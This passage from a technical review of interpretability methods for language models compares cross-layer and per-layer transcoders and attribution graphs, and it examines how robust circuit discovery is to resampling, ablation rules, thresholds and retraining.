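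The PLT graph has a much lower replacement score, although the completeness scores are almost equal. Path length can account for nearly all of the gap in replacement scores. If every step keeps 80% of its input free of errors, a replacement score of 0.61 corresponds to a path of about 2.2 steps, since 0.8 to the power of 2.2 is 0.61. With 78% per step, a score of 0.37 corresponds to 4.0 steps. These lengths are close to the averages for the Zagreb prompt. The calculation is rough and mixes two prompts, but it suggests that the PLT features explain each step about as well and that the PLT graph scores lower because it has more steps. If the model really does take more steps, the PLT graph gets a lower replacement score for showing them.

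### Which Copenhagen picture is right?

The extra steps in the PLT graph for the Zagreb prompt include the seven-step Copenhagen chain that the CLT reduces to features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues also describe Copenhagen features that activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the underlying model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

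The repetition is probably real. In many models, including this one, the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so a signal written early becomes relatively weak unless later layers write it again. An MLP in a late layer can also respond only to what is in the residual stream when it runs, so a CLT feature in layer 1 that supplies part of the layer 9 MLP's output skips a computation that the model has to carry out. One feature is still a fair summary of the later layers if they only keep the Copenhagen signal strong. But if Denmark features help to sustain the signal, the summary is poor because the graph omits a cause of the later Copenhagen activity.

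The CLT's training objective also favours the short version. In Ameisen and colleagues' setup, the sparsity penalty for a feature with activation a is

λ · tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

where λ and c are constants and ‖W‖ is the length of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Suppose seven layers each need a Copenhagen vector of length 1. Seven separate features with equal activations have a total length of 7, while a single feature that writes to all seven layers has a length of √7, or about 2.6. For strong activations the difference is greater still, because the tanh levels off at 1, so the single feature costs about λ and the seven cost about 7λ. The shorter graph is cheaper whether or not the model computes its answer that way.

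*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that CLTs rewrite deep circuits as shallow ones partly because of such sparsity penalties. It also reports preliminary evidence that CLTs and PLTs sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. The work began as a one-week research sprint, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

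PLTs don't skip layers, but they can also misrepresent the model by dividing the work within a layer differently. For example, a toy model on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread computes an absolute value in a single layer, with one neuron for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, and a transcoder can depart from even this simple mechanism.

An experiment on the original model could distinguish between the two explanations of the Copenhagen signal. Researchers would remove the signal from the residual stream about halfway along the chain and let all later layers recompute. If the PLT graph is right, the later Copenhagen and Denmark activity should weaken. If the CLT graph is right, later MLPs should keep writing the Copenhagen signal, because features in layer 1 supply it. Constrained patching, which Ameisen and colleagues normally use, would be unsuitable inside the chain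 because it fixes the MLP outputs throughout the chosen range of layers, which would hide their response to the removal.

Neither design did clearly better in their general perturbation tests. CLTs and PLTs predicted the direction of the model's response about equally well. PLTs had a smaller error one layer after the perturbation, but errors built up slightly faster over several layers in the largest PLTs. These results are averages over many features, so a chain of repeated features could behave quite differently.

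Another option is to compare a graph with a mechanism that researchers have already traced by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses a CLT to do this for the way GPT-2 completes a comparison between numbers. Goodfire takes the results as support for CLTs, but also sees hints that sparse models break a mechanism down differently. Lange, who co-wrote the work on unfaithful circuits, points out that correct behaviour on unfamiliar inputs wouldn't show that a circuit is faithful either, since two different circuits can give the same outputs even on those inputs.

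For the Dallas prompt, a PLT graph would help check the direct connection from Dallas to Austin. If the connection appears only in the CLT graph, the CLT may have collapsed a path through Texas. That explanation is less likely if the connection appears in both graphs.

### Changing the model and the transcoder separately

When two graphs differ, the cause may be the model, the transcoder or both. The route through Texas appears in Haiku, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that it also appears in Gemma-2-2B. Those graphs use different transcoders as well as different models, so if they had differed, we couldn't have told which change was responsible.

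Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, describe a design that separates the two. They change one fact in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, a method that makes small changes to the weights of several MLP layers. The edited model might, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also fine-tune an existing CLT with 426,000 features on the edited model's activations, which gives four graphs for each prompt:

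| | Original transcoder | Fine-tuned transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | D |
| Edited model | B | C |

The difference between A and B is the effect of the edit with the transcoder held fixed. The difference between A and D, or between B and C, is the effect of changing the transcoder with the model held fixed. Because the fine-tuned transcoder starts as a copy of the original, its features keep their numbers and the researchers can compare nodes directly.

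Even with a fixed transcoder, the edit lowered the graph's scores on prompts about the edited fact. Over 20 edits, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, and completeness fell by about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about other subjects. The transcoder therefore became less reliable on the prompts where the researchers wanted to use it.

A simple count of changed nodes was almost useless. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the feature nodes in graph B were inactive in graph A, while 27.2% of the nodes in A disappeared. The nodes found in both graphs therefore make up about 73% of A but less than 6% of B, so B has roughly 13 times as many feature nodes. Most of the new ones probably reflect a transcoder responding to unfamiliar activations, since representing a single fact about the Eiffel Tower is unlikely to require so many features.

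Friedman and Song deal with this by measuring how much activations change on prompts that the edit shouldn't affect. They keep a node only if the change in its activation exceeds the 99th percentile of those background changes. This leaves 14.0% of the nodes in B as gains and 3.2% of those in A as losses. A comparison of transcoders needs a similar baseline, because any two graphs will differ somewhat.

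In the Eiffel Tower example, the features that disappeared include one for the Louvre in Paris, and those that appeared include one for phrases such as "in Rome, Italy". Some other features are less convincing. One ranked near the top in 12 of 25 edits, most of them unrelated, so it probably reflects the editing method. In tests on 24 edits, activating the top 5% of the gained features raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of the most influential features. The two selections did about equally well at suppressing the old answer (−42.4 and −41.3).

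The part of the experiment that changes the transcoder provides less evidence about retraining. Fine-tuning stopped once the transcoder preserved the edited model's predictions as well as the original transcoder had preserved the original model's. With one edited fact, all 20 runs met this condition at the first check, after 100 training steps. Graphs A and D were then almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 between their activations. The two transcoders had started out identical and had little time to diverge, so this similarity isn't evidence that an independent training run would produce the same graph.

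When Friedman and Song edited 50 or more facts at once, fine-tuning lasted much longer and the similarity between A and D fell to about 0.2, although both graphs describe the same unedited model. Fine-tuning a transcoder can therefore change most of what is active in a graph. But the fine-tuned transcoder also preserved the original model's predictions much less well, so the two transcoders were no longer comparable in quality, and the result doesn't show how common checkpoint artefacts are. Researchers could measure that by keeping the four-graph design and replacing the fine-tuned transcoder with one trained from a new random start. They would then have to compare supernodes or paths, because the features would no longer correspond.

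### Comparing models that need different transcoders

A study of several model sizes can't use the same transcoder throughout, so it has to show in some other way that the transcoders don't explain its findings. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they traced how four Qwen-3 models write facts to a long-term memory, manage it (by adding, updating or deleting entries) and read from it to answer questions. For each stage, they switched off the ten features that recurred most often in that stage's graphs. The table shows how much more this changed the probability of the model's answer than switching off random features from the same layers did.

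| Model size | Transcoder | Write | Manage | Read | Same top word as the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | low-L0 | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 | 98.7% |
| 4B | standard | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 | 97.3% |
| 8B | standard | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 | 97.3% |
| 14B | low-L0 | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 | 98.7% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can decide what to do with a memory before they can reliably extract or use its content. However, the smallest and largest models have "low-L0" transcoders, which have fewer active features per token. To check whether this mattered, they compared each replacement model's output with the original's on 50 prompts per stage. They argue that 98.7% agreement at 0.6B rules out transcoder quality as the reason the Write and Read circuits are missing.

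The check is too weak for that conclusion because it shows only that the transcoder can reproduce the answer, while the finding depends on how many features the computation is split among. All the transcoders have 163,840 features per layer, which is 160 times the width of the 0.6B model but only 32 times that of the 14B model. If the 0.6B transcoder splits the Write computation among 100 features, switching off ten of them might have almost no effect. The number of features matters in the 8B model, where the Write effect rose from 0.224 with ten features to 0.358 with 100. The main text gives this comparison for the three larger models but omits the 0.6B model, where it matters most.

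The agreement is also surprisingly high compared with the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model reached, even allowing for their harder prompts. Mao and colleagues don't say whether they added the recorded errors back in for this check. If they did, near-perfect agreement was almost guaranteed. The difference of 1.4 percentage points between the two variants amounts to two prompts out of 150.

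Other results in the paper support the finding better. The 14B model also has a low-L0 transcoder, and its Write and Read circuits are detectable, so this variant doesn't always hide them. With a different memory system, which prompts for keywords and tags, the 0.6B model shows a sizeable Write effect through the same transcoder. The researchers also found the same order in Gemma-3, using transcoders from another source. At 1B, the effect was 0.27 for Manage but only 0.06 for Write and 0.05 for Read. The difference in variants is therefore unlikely to explain the result by itself. The researchers could test the remaining doubt about split features by switching off 100 features at 0.6B and running both kinds of transcoder on one model.

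### Retraining with several seeds

No published study seems to have retrained a CLT with several seeds and compared the resulting graphs. The closest is probably Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of the features of two transcoders for a single layer. A minimal study of graphs would train perhaps five CLTs on one small model, with the same size and sparsity but a different random initialization and data order for each. It would use only checkpoints whose reconstruction error and number of active features per token fall within narrow ranges set in advance. Otherwise, a difference between graphs could simply mean that one transcoder is worse.

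The researchers would then graph the same prompts with every checkpoint and prune each graph to the same completeness, for example 0.7. A fixed node threshold would prune the graphs unequally, because the running total reaches the threshold sooner when a transcoder repeats features. Matching by replacement score would favour short paths. Repeating the comparison at two or three levels of completeness would show whether an apparent difference between checkpoints is an artefact of the threshold.

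For each prompt, the researchers should write down the claim before looking at the new graphs. An example is that at least a quarter of the backward walks from "Austin" pass through Texas. If this is true in all five graphs, the claim holds across retrained transcoders, even if few individual features match. If the share is 0.36 in one graph and near zero in the others, the result is an artefact of one checkpoint, however stable it was across thresholds.

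Training a CLT for a small model takes a moderate amount of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a data-centre GPU. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source training library, reports that training one for Llama-3.2-1B took 17 hours on eight H100s.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100-hours per CLT | H100-hours for five |
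|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (actual run) | 1 million | 300 million | 136 | 680 |
| Gemma 2 2B (estimate) | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 | 1,050 |
| Gemma 2 9B (estimate) | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 | 19,220 |

The training runs can share one stored set of model activations. For the Llama run, Draye and colleagues reduced their stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4 by saving them at lower precision, which introduced an error of 12.5%. Checkpoints trained on a compressed set would all learn from the same distorted data, so it would be worth training at least one on exact activations.

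Making the graphs should take little time by comparison. Mao and colleagues needed about four minutes per graph for an 8B model, so 250 graphs (50 prompts with each of five checkpoints) would take about 17 hours. Grouping the features by hand would take far longer. Friedman and Song's software includes a tool that groups features by fixed rules, based on how they respond to a set of test prompts. Analysts could apply the same rules to every checkpoint, but the tool's groupings are untested, so they would still need to check a sample without knowing which checkpoint each graph came from.

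Five seeds are enough to show that a claim depends heavily on the training run, but not that it holds in nearly every run. A path that appears in only 55% of runs still has a 5% chance of appearing in all five. Agreement could also come from the shared training objective, which favors shorter chains in every CLT. Adding a few sets of PLTs would help detect this. PLTs have far fewer decoder weights, and judging by the number of weights, training a set should take about a seventh of the compute for the same number of features, or around 30 H100-hours for Gemma 2 2B.

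## Sensitivity to prompts, ablation rules and other analysis choices

A path can appear in the graph at every threshold and with every retrained transcoder, yet still depend on the prompt, on the output word the analyst traces back from, or on how the analyst switches parts off to test it. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from studies of an older kind of explanation, the circuit of attention heads and MLP layers.

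### How far the evidence from circuits carries over

The nodes of these circuits are parts of the original model, so there is no transcoder to retrain, and edges from two runs can be compared directly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers and 32,491 possible edges. To find a circuit, researchers estimate how much the model's output changes when an edge carries a value from a different prompt. They average this change over a dataset of prompts that share a task and keep the edges with the largest effects.

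An attribution graph describes a single prompt, and its edge weights come from the local replacement model, so building one involves no averaging or ablation. Results on resampled data therefore matter only when someone generalises from a graph, for example from the Dallas prompt to how Haiku finds state capitals. Results on ablation rules matter when someone tests a graph in the model. The results on cut-offs transfer most directly, because both methods rank edges and discard those with low scores.

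None of this shows how much feature graphs vary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open question whether circuits made of features are as non-unique as those made of heads and layers.

### What replaces a removed part

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output, because later layers still need some value in its place. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt.

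These rules can give different results for the same component, because resampling measures only the effect of what distinguishes two prompts, while zero ablation also includes the effect of what they have in common. Suppose an MLP layer encodes that the answer to the Dallas prompt should be a capital. The layer has almost the same value on a prompt about the state containing Chicago, so resampling from that prompt changes little. Replacing the value with zero may stop the model from giving a capital at all.

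Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation procedure. A high score therefore reflects the ablation method as well as the circuit. Researchers can compare two circuits by their scores only if they ablate both in the same way.

Results also depend on whether a study ablates whole components or individual edges. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges that the discovery method rejected. When Makou and colleagues kept only the selected edges, measured accuracy fell by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore pass a test of its components even though its selected edges are not enough to do the task.

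### Circuit discovery as statistical estimation

A circuit found from a dataset is an estimate, and a different sample of prompts might have given a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and related methods. EAP-IG estimates how much the output would change if an edge carried its value from a corrupted prompt, without running the model separately for every edge. It multiplies the difference between the edge's two values by the gradient of the output, averaged over several steps between the clean and corrupted prompts.

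They first calculated the effects of edges exactly for GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing "Mary" in sentences about Mary and John. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half the mean effect. It was larger with EAP, the simpler approximation without integrated gradients, and often exceeded the mean.

An average over many prompts can still be precise despite that much variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. But many edges have similar scores near the cut-off, so even a small error can change which of them are kept. The variation between prompts is more important for someone reading an attribution graph, because an edge that matters in one sentence may matter much less in the next, even if both graphs are correct.

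Méloux and colleagues then varied the data in three ways. They resampled the same dataset 100 times with replacement (the bootstrap), generated new datasets, and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives averages over the two tasks used in all three experiments: the Mary and John task and one that asks for a later year than the one in the prompt. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

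| What changed | Mean edge overlap (Jaccard) | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

This result is doubtful evidence for Méloux and colleagues' conclusion that sampling noise disturbs the circuits more than changes in wording do. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size, so a gap of 0.43 to 0.75 suggests that the experiments started from different data or from datasets of different sizes. On the Mary and John task, the error for Llama-3.2-1B was 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new datasets. The bootstrap circuits imitated the model poorly, and there may be many unrelated ways for a circuit to do that.

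Stability also varied widely between tasks. Every bootstrap sample gave the same circuit for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, while the overlap for the instruction-tuned Llama model on the year task was 0.33.

Changing the method's settings also had large effects. On the year task, six of seven configurations for the instruction-tuned Llama had almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20. But one of those six gave a 10-edge circuit whose overlap with the 28-edge reference circuit was only 0.086, or three shared edges. On the Mary and John task, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

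Analysts can also vary how strongly they corrupt the prompt. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the representation of the input, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. For GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a strength of around 0.2. An analyst who tests only one strength can't tell whether it falls in a range where the overlap is erratic.

When they varied several settings together on the year task, 330 runs selected only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges at least once. Just four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and the most frequent, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. The set of excluded edges was therefore far more consistent across runs than the set of selected edges.

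Some of this instability may be specific to the EAP family. Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set amount. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy on a copying task, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2–15%.

### Whether two analysts would report the same thing

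Low edge overlap might be harmless if every circuit led to the same written conclusion. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether this holds for statements that a company might file as technical documentation under the EU AI Act. The study used GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and varied seven analysis choices in combination, taking every option from a published implementation.

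A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour mainly arises (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate F is the probability that two randomly chosen combinations of settings give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of combinations and n_c is the number that lead to statement c. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's criterion, and F was 0.73 among these. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41%, which is below the 80% that Mahale set as the loosest standard for filing such a statement.

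Making all analysts agree on one choice helped only a little:

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 0.732 |
| Evaluation metric | 0.594 |
| Ablation rule | 0.701 |
| Discovery objective | 0.702 |
| Threshold | 0.707 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 0.709 |
| Prompt template | 0.723 |
| Random seed (which prompts are sampled) | 0.731 |

Circuit size explains much more. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and comparing only circuits of equal size reduced the flip rate to 0.27. Much of the apparent contradiction between the two most common statements, "early layers, distributed" and "late layers, sparse", comes from comparing circuits that keep almost a third of the model's edges with circuits that keep very few. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same statement, which must have been "early layers, distributed", because no other statement is both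 common enough and plausible for circuits of that size. These circuits make up two-thirds of the cases behind that statement.

The 0.27 figure understates how often the statement flips, because it includes the two largest sizes, at which every circuit leads to the same statement. Excluding those sizes and recalculating from Mahale's results gives a flip rate of about 0.45.

Many of these circuits also hardly work. A third of the 7,561 have only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits answered correctly about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing between two names. They probably passed because one of the four metrics, comprehensiveness, rejected almost nothing (13 of 3,960 combinations), while the others rejected 63–78%. Comprehensiveness measures how much behaviour is lost when the circuit is removed, so a few important edges can score well even if they cannot do the task alone. Every setting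 in the study has a published precedent, but a careful analyst would not report a circuit that performs at chance. The 73% is better read as a warning about unchecked defaults than as an estimate of how much two careful analysts would disagree.

### Different circuits, one computation

Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can differ in structure and still describe the same computation. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and must continue with D. They kept this rule fixed and varied how often the tokens appeared in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with three samples per condition, which produced 75 circuits.

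The circuits for different frequency bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences alone are weak evidence that the model copies rare words by a special mechanism, because edges found in only one band also helped on the others. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues could also swap internal representations between bands.

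Redundancy can cause this. If two attention heads both copy D, removing one changes little because the other still works. ACDC removes whichever it tries first, then keeps the other because it has become essential. A slight change in the prompts can reverse the choice. Attribution graph pruning scores all nodes before cutting any, so it would give the two routes similar influence scores, but both could then fall below the threshold.

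A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Makou and colleagues checked this with small transformers trained to follow two different rules, depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and their procedure detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the smallest accuracy advantage it could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so smaller specialisations may exist. The test did not cover differences at particular token positions or in the features inside a component.

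Mahale rejects this explanation for the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Two of those circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but circuits with their accuracies would agree on almost 60% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Circuits that perform at chance will not agree with one another, whatever mechanism the model uses. Among the largest circuits, accuracy is 95% and raw agreement is 92%, so kappa depends on a few mistakes. The seed also determines which prompts are sampled, and Mahale doesn't say whether all the circuits were tested on the same ones. If the comparison used outputs for different prompts, kappa would be close to zero for any set of circuits. The two studies also used different tasks and discovery methods, so each conclusion could be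 right for the circuits in that study.

Comparing nodes instead of edges can overstate the agreement between circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports pairs of circuits for the same task that share only 4–6% of their edges but 49–67% of their nodes. For the Mary and John task, the node overlap is 64%, but the two circuits contain 68% and 73% of all nodes, and random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. Most of the node overlap is therefore due to the size of the circuits.

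### When the same effect is enough

In *CircuitSteer*, the steering vectors agreed better than the edges between the two random draws of example texts, for toxicity (0.90 against 0.77) as well as for sycophancy (0.97 against 0.58, as above). This appears to be a strong case for tolerating structural differences.

Averaging accounts for much of the agreement between vectors. If two groups contain equally many features, with perpendicular decoder vectors of equal length, the averages of those vectors have a cosine similarity of

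cosine = 2J / (1 + J)

where J is the Jaccard index of the features. The feature overlaps in *CircuitSteer* were 0.86 for toxicity and 0.62 for sycophancy, which give 0.93 and 0.77. Shared features alone therefore predict the agreement for toxicity. The excess for sycophancy probably arises because the method selects features whose decoder vectors point in similar directions. Its edges connect features in neighbouring measured layers that are active on the same inputs and have similar decoder vectors, so an edge is not a measured effect of one feature on another.

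The two draws also resembled each other more than they resembled the main circuit. In a separate test, which seems to use the same two draws, their edge overlap with the original circuit was only 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for sycophancy. That test also changed the contrast prompts, the neutral texts that the method uses to decide which features are specific to a behaviour:

| Behaviour | Change from the original | Edge overlap | Vector similarity | Reduction in the behaviour |
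|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | none | 1 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity | all examples redrawn | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.175 |
| Toxicity | contrast prompts from general web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy | none | 1 | 1 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy | all examples redrawn | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.073 |
| Sycophancy | new contrast prompts of the same kind | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Sycophancy | contrast prompts from Wikipedia text | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |

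Two of the sycophancy circuits have nearly the same edge overlap with the original, 0.22 and 0.20, but one steers as well as the original, with a reduction of 0.073, and the other has little effect. A user could not have predicted this difference from edge overlap, so low overlap is not a reason to reject the effective circuit for steering.

On Gemma-2-2B, changing one threshold cut the toxicity circuit from 3,105 edges to 23, and steering with the smaller circuit reduced toxicity by 0.074, compared with 0.051 for the larger one. If steering works at least as well with 23 edges as with 3,105, its success can't be evidence for most of the larger circuit.

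*CircuitSteer* describes its results as stable across thresholds because, apart from one extreme setting, they moved by at most 0.044, while the standard deviation between prompts was about 0.2. But the change should be compared with the standard error of the average, which is only about 0.03 if the average covers the 50 evaluation prompts that target the behaviour. A change of 0.044 is also large next to the default result of 0.051. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a real dependence on the thresholds.

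The same effect is enough to support a claim about mechanism only if a different mechanism would be unlikely to produce it. Suppose the graph for one wording of the Dallas question runs through Texas, and the graph for another has only a direct connection to Austin. Both graphs explain the answer "Austin", so the answer can't settle whether the model used Texas. If instead each graph has a Texas step made of different features, and each set of features does the same job on both wordings, the difference in features is harmless.

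Makou and colleagues come close to this standard because they tried each circuit on the other conditions, looked for a shared core and checked that their test could detect a real difference. Equal average accuracy would not have been enough, since two circuits can each be right 80% of the time and fail on different prompts. A successful comparison supports only what the circuits have in common. If a circuit without some edge works as well as one with it, the analyst can't call that edge necessary, though it may still be active in the model.

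### A guarantee against changes in the dataset

*Certified Circuits*, a paper from February 2026, aims for provable stability. Its method runs a discovery algorithm on many random subsamples of the dataset and takes a vote across the runs on each component. It certifies the decision only if no change to the dataset, up to a stated number of examples, could reverse it, and abstains if the vote is too close.

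A simplified version shows why such a guarantee is possible. Suppose each example enters a subsample with probability p, and someone adds or removes r examples. A subsample contains none of the affected examples with probability (1 − p)^r, and in that case the algorithm returns the same circuit as before. The frequency with which it selects any component can therefore change by at most

1 − (1 − p)^r

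With p = 0.1 and r = 3, this is 0.271. A component selected in 80% of subsamples would still be selected in at least 52.9% after any three changes, so a majority vote would keep it. A component selected in 60% could fall below half, so its selection is not certified. Researchers estimate these frequencies from a finite number of subsamples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

A smaller p protects against more changes but leaves each run with less data. With p = 0.1 and 1,000 prompts, each run sees about 100 prompts, and the certificate in the example covers changes to only three of the 1,000. Paraphrasing the whole dataset changes every prompt, which is far more than the certificate covers.

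The certificate also applies to only one discovery algorithm with one ablation rule, metric and threshold. In Mahale's grid, resampling the prompts with a new seed accounted for almost none of the disagreement, so a certificate against small changes in the data would leave nearly all of the disagreement in place. Stability under such changes doesn't show that a component is faithful to the model either, since an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same edges would receive a perfect certificate.

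An attribution graph has no dataset to subsample, but an analyst could apply the same idea to a general claim. They would make graphs for, say, 100 prompts about cities and state capitals, record whether each graph has a path through the state, and certify the majority result. A simple majority gives a stronger guarantee without subsampling. If 80 of the 100 graphs have the path, removing any 59 graphs would still leave a majority with it.

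### Varying several choices together

With seven choices and three options for each, changing one choice at a time takes 15 runs, including the default, while trying every combination would take 3⁷ = 2,187. The smaller set misses effects that appear only when non-default options are combined. For example, the Texas path might disappear only when a particular transcoder is used with a particular threshold. If neither is the default, none of the 15 runs would include both.

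Much of that computation is avoidable because some choices come after the slowest step. Mahale's original plan had 18,480 combinations but needed only 1,540 discovery runs, since each run could be scored with four metrics and three thresholds. For attribution graphs, computing the graph is the slow step and pruning takes almost no time. Five checkpoints, 20 prompts and two choices of output to trace back from make 200 graphs, which would take about 13 hours at Mao and colleagues' four minutes per graph. Pruning each graph under nine settings then gives 1,800 results. Nobody can read 1,800 graphs, so the claim has to be one that a program can check, such as a minimum share of backward walks that pass through Texas.

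If there are still too many combinations to test, the analyst can test a random sample. If a claim holds in all of 59 randomly drawn combinations, the analyst can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 5% of all combinations. The required sample size doesn't depend on how many choices there are. With three options per choice, a failure that needs two particular options affects one combination in nine, and 59 draws would miss it about 0.1% of the time. A failure that needs three particular options affects one in 27, and 59 draws would miss it about 11% of the time.

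When a claim fails, the analyst can start from the failing combination and reset choices to their defaults one at a time until the claim holds again. This takes at most seven more runs in the example and usually shows which choices are responsible. Applying the same procedure to a few successful combinations would show whether those choices matter in general or only together.

The draws should give each real alternative a fair chance. In Mahale's grid, five ablation rules could each be paired with four types of corrupted prompt, while the other two used no corrupted prompt. Weighting all 22 options equally gives those two rules 2/22 of the weight, although they are two of the seven rules. Drawing the ablation rule first and then the type of corruption would give each rule the same weight. Analysts should also decide beforehand which graphs are good enough to count, for example by requiring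 a minimum completeness, and report how many combinations they discarded under each option. Otherwise most of the results can come from one lenient metric. In Mahale's grid, comprehensiveness was one of four metrics but accounted for 52% of the circuits.

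## Testing a graph by predicting interventions

A claim can hold across prompts, thresholds, checkpoints and ablation rules without being true of the model. To test whether it is, an analyst has to change something inside the original model and compare the result with what the graph predicts.

### From an edge to a prediction

A useful prediction specifies the feature, the change the analyst will make to it, and the sign, size and order of the effects. In the invented Dallas graph, the two Texas features together supply 60% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 60% of the input to the output "Austin". If all inputs are positive and the analyst sets both Texas features to zero, "say Austin" should lose 60% of its input and "Austin" should lose 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of its input. If the remaining input to "say Austin" is below its cut-off, the feature switches off and "Austin" loses the full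 60%. If the model had memorised the answer instead, the change would have little effect on "Austin".

When a graph shows two parallel paths, interventions can test whether one runs through the other. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the name and another from the word "sport". Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each group of features separately. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the answer but a smaller one on the other group, as expected if neither path runs through the other.

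People can easily find an explanation that fits a result they have already seen. When Haiku computes 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changes the answer from 95 to 98. The new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answers 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and warn against reading much into the digits.

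### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature is awkward to change because it writes to many layers. If an analyst added the change at every layer while the model ran, they could count some of the effect twice. For example, a feature in layer 1 might write to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model the layer 3 output may be partly a response to the layer 2 output. The change at layer 2 would then produce some of the change at layer 3, and the analyst would add it again.

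Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on the unchanged prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers for the change.
3. Add the feature's altered contribution to the recorded MLP output y(ℓ) of each layer ℓ in the range.
4. Hold those outputs fixed and let all later MLPs respond normally.

The altered output is

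y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a · d(ℓ)

where a is the feature's activation, d(ℓ) is the vector it writes to layer ℓ, and M is the factor by which the analyst multiplies the activation. M = 0 removes the feature and M = −1 reverses it.

No MLP within the patched range can respond to the change. If the patch covers layers 1 to 5, a feature in layer 3 may receive a different input, but the MLPs up to layer 5 still produce their fixed outputs. The choice of last layer therefore determines which effects can appear.

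This allows a precise prediction from the graph. In the acronym example, whose answer is "DAG", the features for "Analytics" act mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 as they extended the patch to later layers, then shrink, because a longer patch stops the later features from responding. A prediction about the shape of this curve is less likely to be right by chance than a prediction that the answer will become less likely.

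An alternative, iterative patching, also recalculates the features inside the range. It captures more of the intervention's effects, but errors accumulate because the transcoder encodes and decodes the activations repeatedly. It also changes more than the named feature, so it is a less precise test of a particular edge.

The researchers keep attention patterns fixed in both the graph and these experiments. If a feature acts by redirecting attention, neither would show that effect, so the two would agree.

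### Direct and knock-on effects

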